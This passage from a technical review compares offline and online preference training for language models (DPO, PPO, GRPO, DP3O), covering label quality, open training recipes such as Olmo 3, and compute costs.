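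The experiments trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same prompts with either stored responses from other models (offline) or fresh responses from the policy (online). The same reward model scored both sets of responses, and each run saw the same number of examples. With the ordinary losses, online training had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched the online results for DPO, GRPO and KTO. For GRPO, the offline run took less than a sixth as long as the online run.

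Replacing the reference model accounted for most of the improvement, though clipping was also necessary to close the gap. DPO scales each pair's gradient by σ(−β·h), which falls from 0.5 to 0.12 as h rises from 0 to 20 with β = 0.1. Replacing the reference with a recent policy brings h back close to zero and restores the gradient. It also removes the anchor to the original model, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further, which has little to do with whether the data resemble fresh samples. The modified runs also needed different learning rates or gradient limits.

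Liu and colleagues give a different explanation, based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that on-policy samples and clipping both bring training closer to people's perception of what a model is likely to write. They acknowledge that a theory developed for monetary gambles may not apply to text, and their experiments don't measure anyone's perception, but the practical results don't depend on the theory.

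They also warn that the method does not work with every dataset. Training on the quarter of responses least likely under the starting model gave significantly worse results. Each of these responses had a geometric mean token probability below about 70%. So the stored data must already resemble what the model would write, which fits the results from InCo-DPO.

In mathematics, the method made infrequent sampling workable for GRPO. Sampling every 64 updates instead of every update significantly hurt ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the method, GRPO sampled at that interval matched fully online GRPO at 59.3% on MATH500. Replacing the reference after every update made training collapse, but replacing it every 12 to 24 updates worked. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs in mathematics, which also used a moving reference, worked with a sampling interval of 100 updates. How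 stale the samples can be therefore seems to depend on the loss and on how the reference is handled.

This method does not apply directly to EXPO, because both changes act on the ratio π_θ/π_ref and EXPO's preference term contains no reference policy. Replacing the reference in EXPO's regulariser would require sampling new responses from each new reference, making the training semi-online.

### How much comes from the labels

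Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, kept the stored responses and improved their labels. Their method, DP3O, first fits an explicit reward model to the stored pairs. It then trains the policy with DPO, but replaces the label "y_w won" with a probability of (1 − α)·p̂ + α, where p̂ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that y_w is better. If p̂ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the target probability is 0.9 instead of 1.

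They compared DP3O with iterative DPO, in which the policy writes eight responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on them. This happened in three rounds, each with a new third of the prompts. All methods started from the same Pythia 2.8B model and the same human dialogue data, relabelled by a "golden" reward model that also judged the results. Each win rate averages comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses:

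| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

In this test, DP3O closes only half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, although Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's. DP3O uses exactly the same responses as DPO, so that half of the improvement doesn't require new ones. The other half could come from new responses, from choosing the best and worst of eight responses, or from repeated rounds of training.

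Much of DP3O's gain seems to come from the explicit reward model. Soft labels from DPO's implicit reward worked less well, and two methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO. In another test, DPO's implicit reward could memorise randomly flipped labels, while the explicit reward model could not. But the soft labels also give DPO a finite target even when each pair has only one label, so part of the gain may come from better regularisation.

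The first-round results are also evidence that explicit reward modelling does not account for all of the gain. An explicit reward model had already ranked responses from the starting model in that round, but the policy was 22 points behind DPO. However, the policy had seen only a third of the prompts, so the effect of newer responses on the later improvement can't be separated from the effect of more training.

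Lanchantin and colleagues used the same labeller in every run, which provides the missing control, and refreshing the responses still helped greatly. Better labels and fresher responses therefore appear to be separate sources of improvement.

Fresh responses can also do harm if the labeller is poor. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted the original preferences with 45% noise, iterative DPO's average win rate fell to 11.3%, while DPO reached 37.6% and DP3O 39.9%. Each round of iterative DPO trained the policy on more of the reward model's mistakes. With 30% noise, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than DPO (54.4% against 49.1%), but DP3O's was the highest at 59.6%.

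DP3O's lead was smaller on larger models. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% against DPO's 15.1% for Mistral 7B, and 19.3% against 18.2% for Llama 3 8B. On Llama, its raw win rate was slightly lower than DPO's. EXPO's preference term could use the same soft labels without new responses, although DP3O itself is not a separable loss.

### Outputs missing from the stored pairs

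A narrower comparison shows what can happen to responses that appear in no preference pair. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into settings for a loudspeaker. A valid answer is two coordinates in a fixed format. The researchers built a reward map from about 90,000 user judgements and used it both to score GRPO's samples and to construct DPO's pairs.

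The table gives the percentage of answers in the correct format on an unfamiliar group of requests:

| β | DPO, 0.5B model | DPO, 1.5B model | GRPO, 0.5B model | GRPO, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

DPO's rejected responses included badly formatted answers, but a fixed set cannot include every formatting mistake. As the policy changed, it could make new mistakes without increasing the DPO loss. GRPO sampled such mistakes as they appeared and gave each one the lowest reward.

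The test does not fully isolate the effect of sampling. GRPO received an explicit penalty for invalid answers, and some of DPO's preferred responses were high-reward settings found by searching the map rather than produced by the starting model. The erratic results for the larger DPO model also suggest that the training settings mattered a great deal.

Running DPO after GRPO, on pairs drawn mostly from the GRPO model's own samples, gave the best single result. It raised the 1.5B model's score from 0.52 to 0.60, where 1 is the best setting on the map. But the same sequence lowered the score in three of the five configurations tested on that model.

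This task would be a good test of EXPO, whose regulariser would penalise the policy for moving away from correctly formatted reference answers. Stylianou and colleagues did not include such a regulariser.

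## DPO and PPO in full training pipelines

Developers choosing between DPO and PPO are usually choosing between whole training recipes, which also differ in their reward models, prompts, tuning and computing budgets. Two large comparisons from 2024 found that PPO performed better than DPO. Since then, the best-documented open recipes have mostly used offline DPO followed by on-policy reinforcement learning.

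### A well-tuned PPO

In early 2024, DPO and similar methods often led academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and algorithms such as PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the mismatch in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*

Xu and colleagues' opening example has the same reference policy as Song and colleagues' counterexample, (0.5, 0.5, 0), but only one label, which prefers the first response to the second. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises DPO's loss, although it gives the unlabelled third response 90% of the time, while RLHF produces (1, 0, 0). Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy RLHF can reach from the same labels also minimises DPO's loss, but that RLHF cannot reach all of DPO's minimisers. As in the earlier example, DPO's training need not end at the bad policy.

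A test on safety preferences suggests that a mismatch between the data and the model makes DPO less effective in practice. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe answers only about 55% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to about 72%, while PPO exceeded 99%. An iterative version of DPO, which used a reward model to label fresh responses, matched PPO on safety but was less helpful.

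Much of the paper concerns PPO's settings, three of which made a difference. Normalising the advantages to zero mean and unit standard deviation within each batch made training more stable. Larger batches brought the biggest gain, especially on code. The third change replaced the fixed reference model with a slowly moving average of the policy, so the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to its starting point. Some of PPO's earlier poor results may therefore have come from bad tuning. But the moving reference also changes the objective, so this version of PPO no longer optimises the J that DPO's derivation starts from.

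On Anthropic's dialogue data, a separate reward model scored DPO's answers 0.61 on average, iterative DPO's 0.68 and PPO's 0.72, so iteration closed more than half of the gap without PPO. The gap between DPO and PPO was far larger on code. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% when it could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, the previous best. Ordinary DPO degraded the model so badly that it solved none.

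The code results are weak evidence about preference learning, however, because PPO's reward came from running each new program against tests. PPO therefore received correct feedback on every program it generated, while DPO trained only on stored pairs. Xu and colleagues' claim that PPO surpasses other methods "in all cases" is also slightly too strong. For the 7-billion-parameter model on APPS, another set of programming problems, plain supervised fine-tuning did marginally better than PPO.

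### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Ivison and colleagues used learned reward models throughout and changed one ingredient at a time. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that averaged 56.8 over their tests, which covered knowledge, reasoning, code, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table gives the effect of each change on the average score:

| Ingredient | Comparison | Effect on average score |
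|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Worst to best of 14 datasets, all with DPO | +9.5 |
| Algorithm | DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| Reward-model size | 13B to 70B, same preference data | +0.6 |
| Reward-model data | One dataset to a mixture, 13B reward model | −0.6 |
| Prompts | Some general prompts replaced by maths and code prompts | −0.3 to −0.4 |

The two worst datasets account for part of the measured effect of data. Both came from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots, and training on them cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with one and 58.1 with the other. Without those two, the range is still 4.8 points, about seven times the effect of switching from DPO to PPO. How the labels were made mattered more than dataset size. HelpSteer, which has 9,270 examples and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, did as well as Anthropic's dialogue data,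 which has 158,530 examples.

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Averaged across the datasets, its lead was largest in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness. The whole safety advantage came from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO reduced safety much less than DPO did. On three of the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO. Most of the reasoning advantage also came from a single dataset. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models more often wrote out their working on mathematical problems, which may explain part of that advantage.

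Better reward models improved the trained policies surprisingly little. Using the 70B reward model to pick the best of 16 answers raised the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the 13B model. After PPO training, the policies trained with the two models were only 0.6 points apart, mainly from a rise in GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%. Training the 13B reward model on a mixture of datasets raised its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, yet the policy trained with it was worse. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward model with a higher benchmark score will train a better policy.

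Extra prompts helped only when they closely matched the test and the reward model was strong. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70B reward model, PPO raised accuracy from the starting model's 46% to 62%. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with these prompts than with UltraFeedback's, probably because it couldn't score unfamiliar mathematics reliably. This is consistent with Li and Xu's bandit results, which suggested that out-of-preference prompts are useful only to the extent that the reward model scores responses to them accurately.

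In a further test with Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model 65.8. Using the maths and code prompts with the 70B reward model cut the average to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. Ivison and colleagues say only that the mixed prompts did not improve performance. They also write that DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, although their own results show the reverse.

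They recommended PPO with a good synthetic dataset and a large reward model. Their evidence supported this, but it required a much more complex training setup than DPO for a gain of one or two points on the same data.

### What open recipes use

Later in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, where most of Ivison's team worked, released the *Tulu 3* recipe. The institute tried both DPO and PPO for preference training and chose DPO. It collected responses from its own models and others, had GPT-4o rate them, and paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a lower-rated one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) counts 271,000 prompts in the 8B recipe and estimates that GPT-4o's ratings cost about $10,000, while Lambert gives about a million pairs for the preference stage.

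Tülu 3 followed DPO with a third, on-policy stage called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to determine the reward. The institute's next models, OLMo 2, kept the same sequence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the last stage used PPO until the 32B model, when a switch to GRPO removed the need for a reward model. The answer checker supplied the reward under both algorithms, but Tülu 3's PPO had initialised its value model from a reward model, and GRPO has no value model.

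Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *Olmo 3*. They trained "Think" models, which write long reasoning before answering, and "Instruct" models, which answer directly. Both kinds went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

The Think models' DPO data contain 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, so the pairs needed no labelling. The Instruct models' data contain 260,000 prompts and also include multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Using a stronger judge and newer models at first made the judged pairs worse, because both responses in a pair tended to be good. Including weaker rejected responses solved the problem.

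Reinforcement learning for the Think models used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, precise instructions and chat. Programs checked answers to the first three kinds, and a Qwen3 32B judge scored chat answers from 0 to 1. The algorithm was a modified GRPO with no KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues report that removing the penalty allowed larger changes to the policy without over-optimisation or instability. In Song and colleagues' theorem, RLHF's advantage comes from that penalty, so the theorem can't explain this stage's gains. Checking answers with programs probably made the penalty less necessary, because a policy can't raise that kind of reward simply by finding text that a reward model overrates.

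Other open developers order the stages differently or leave one out. SmolLM3's developers used preference training without reinforcement learning. For Apertus 1.5 8B, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, so on-policy training comes before the offline stage.

Outsiders cannot tell how common any of these sequences is among the leading commercial models. Lambert writes that ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, but that developers of the most complex models have not released the full details. The evidence about offline DPO in complete pipelines therefore comes mostly from smaller open models, and much of it comes from one institute.

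### What each stage adds

Ettinger and colleagues tested the DPO and reinforcement learning stages separately and together on the 7B Think model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The average covers ten tests. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check:

| Stages | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
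|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, almost the sum of their separate gains. The model seems to learn different things from the two stages, since DPO lowered the score for following precise instructions while reinforcement learning raised it well above its starting level. DPO also made the model more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model's existing good answers more frequent.

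Each row comes from a single evaluation. Based on the variation Ettinger and colleagues measured between repeated evaluations, the averages are uncertain by about 0.2 points, not counting variation between training runs.

The released models show a similar division of labour. These are scores after each stage, with the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | RL |
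|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 32B Instruct | AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| 32B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B Think | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| 32B Think | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

DPO produced all the improvement in chat, and reinforcement learning then reversed some of it. When the developers extended the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, AIME 2025 rose further, to 78.1, while AlpacaEval fell to 69.1, its level before DPO. On-policy training improved the abilities that its rewards measured most reliably.

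DPO improved Olmo 3 even when the preferred responses were poor targets for imitation. Fine-tuning a development version of the 7B model directly on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, paired with bad ones from Qwen3 0.6B, raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. Pan and colleagues found nearly the opposite, but their starting model could still learn from imitating the better answers, whereas Ettinger and colleagues suspect that theirs had already trained on better responses than Qwen3 32B's.

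### What the stages cost

Memory is the easiest cost to compare. With the usual version of Adam, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes for weights, gradients and the optimiser's records, and each frozen one takes 2. For a 13-billion-parameter policy, this gives:

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 234 GB |
| DPO with stored reference scores, or EXPO | Policy | None | 208 GB |
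| PPO, 13B reward model | Policy, value model | Reference, reward model | 468 GB |
| PPO, 70B reward model | Policy, value model | Reference, reward model | 582 GB |
| GRPO without a KL penalty, answers checked by a program | Policy | None | 208 GB |

These totals leave out the working memory for each batch and the extra copies of the policy that generate responses, each of which adds at least 26 GB. The last row shows that on-policy training no longer has to hold more models on the training processors than DPO does, and its main extra work is generating responses.

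Responses from Olmo 3's 32B Think model averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The reinforcement learning run used 20 machines to generate them and 8 to train, and the training machines still spent three quarters of their time waiting. In one representative run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation used about 5 times as much computation as training for the 32B model and 14 times as much for the 7B one. With better software, they repeated a 7B run in 6 days instead of about 15 and got similar results.

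For the 32B model, the DPO stage was much cheaper than reinforcement learning. A full sweep over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 processors per run, so no single run can have used more than about 1,150 processor-hours. The first reinforcement learning stage took about five days, including at least a day lost to instability. Extending it took another 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the extension cost roughly $226,000, compared with at most $2,300 for a DPO run.

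The gap is somewhat overstated because DPO's figure excludes generating its training data. The two Qwen models had to write 400,000 responses, many with long reasoning, to produce the 200,000 pairs. Teams with modest resources can run smaller reproductions. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a rerun of the 7B Instruct recipe that used eight processors for one pass of DPO. Reinforcement learning then ran for 450 steps, with eight new responses to each prompt.

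That rerun set DPO's β to 5, whereas most experiments in research papers use 0.1 or less. The value makes sense if the loss averages each log-ratio over the response's tokens, as Tülu 3's version of DPO does. For a 500-token response, a β of 5 then has the same effect as 0.01 in the ordinary loss. Copying β from one implementation to another could therefore make it wrong by a factor of several hundred.

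Both stages need tuning. Olmo 3's developers searched over the learning rate and the amount of data for DPO, because its performance peaks and then declines. OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the recipe for Llama 3.1 had used. A proper search was too expensive for reinforcement learning, so Ettinger and colleagues tried datasets one at a time, tested changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics, and reused the 7B model's data mixture for the 32B model. PPO also involves tuning the settings that Xu and colleagues identified, and Ivison and colleagues found that tuning the strength of the KL penalty was important too, particularly with the smaller reward model.

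### What the recipes leave mixed together

None of these results isolates the effect of on-policy sampling. Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO the same starting model and labels, but PPO also had a separate reward model and a different loss. In Xu and colleagues' code experiments, PPO also had true rewards. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage added about 105,000 prompts with checkable answers or a judge's scores, so some of its gains come from information the DPO stage didn't have. A proper control would store responses from the DPO model, check them with the same programs and train offline on the results. Lanchantin and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind and found that fresh responses helped.

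The recipes give good evidence that offline training is useful even when on-policy training follows. Olmo 3's preference pairs contained no responses generated by the model itself, yet after reinforcement learning the model scored 2.2 points higher with the DPO stage than without it. This doesn't show that offline training could replace reinforcement learning.

No published recipe appears to use EXPO's regulariser, which applies a −log π_θ term to reference samples. The closest examples apply the same term to other text. OpenAI added it to PPO for InstructGPT, using pretraining data, and Meta added it to DPO for Llama 3, using the preferred responses and a weight of 0.2. Olmo 3's results suggest that using preferred responses can be risky, since imitating them made that model worse. Reference samples would avoid that problem, but they couldn't have produced the improvement that came from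 contrasting Qwen's good and bad answers.
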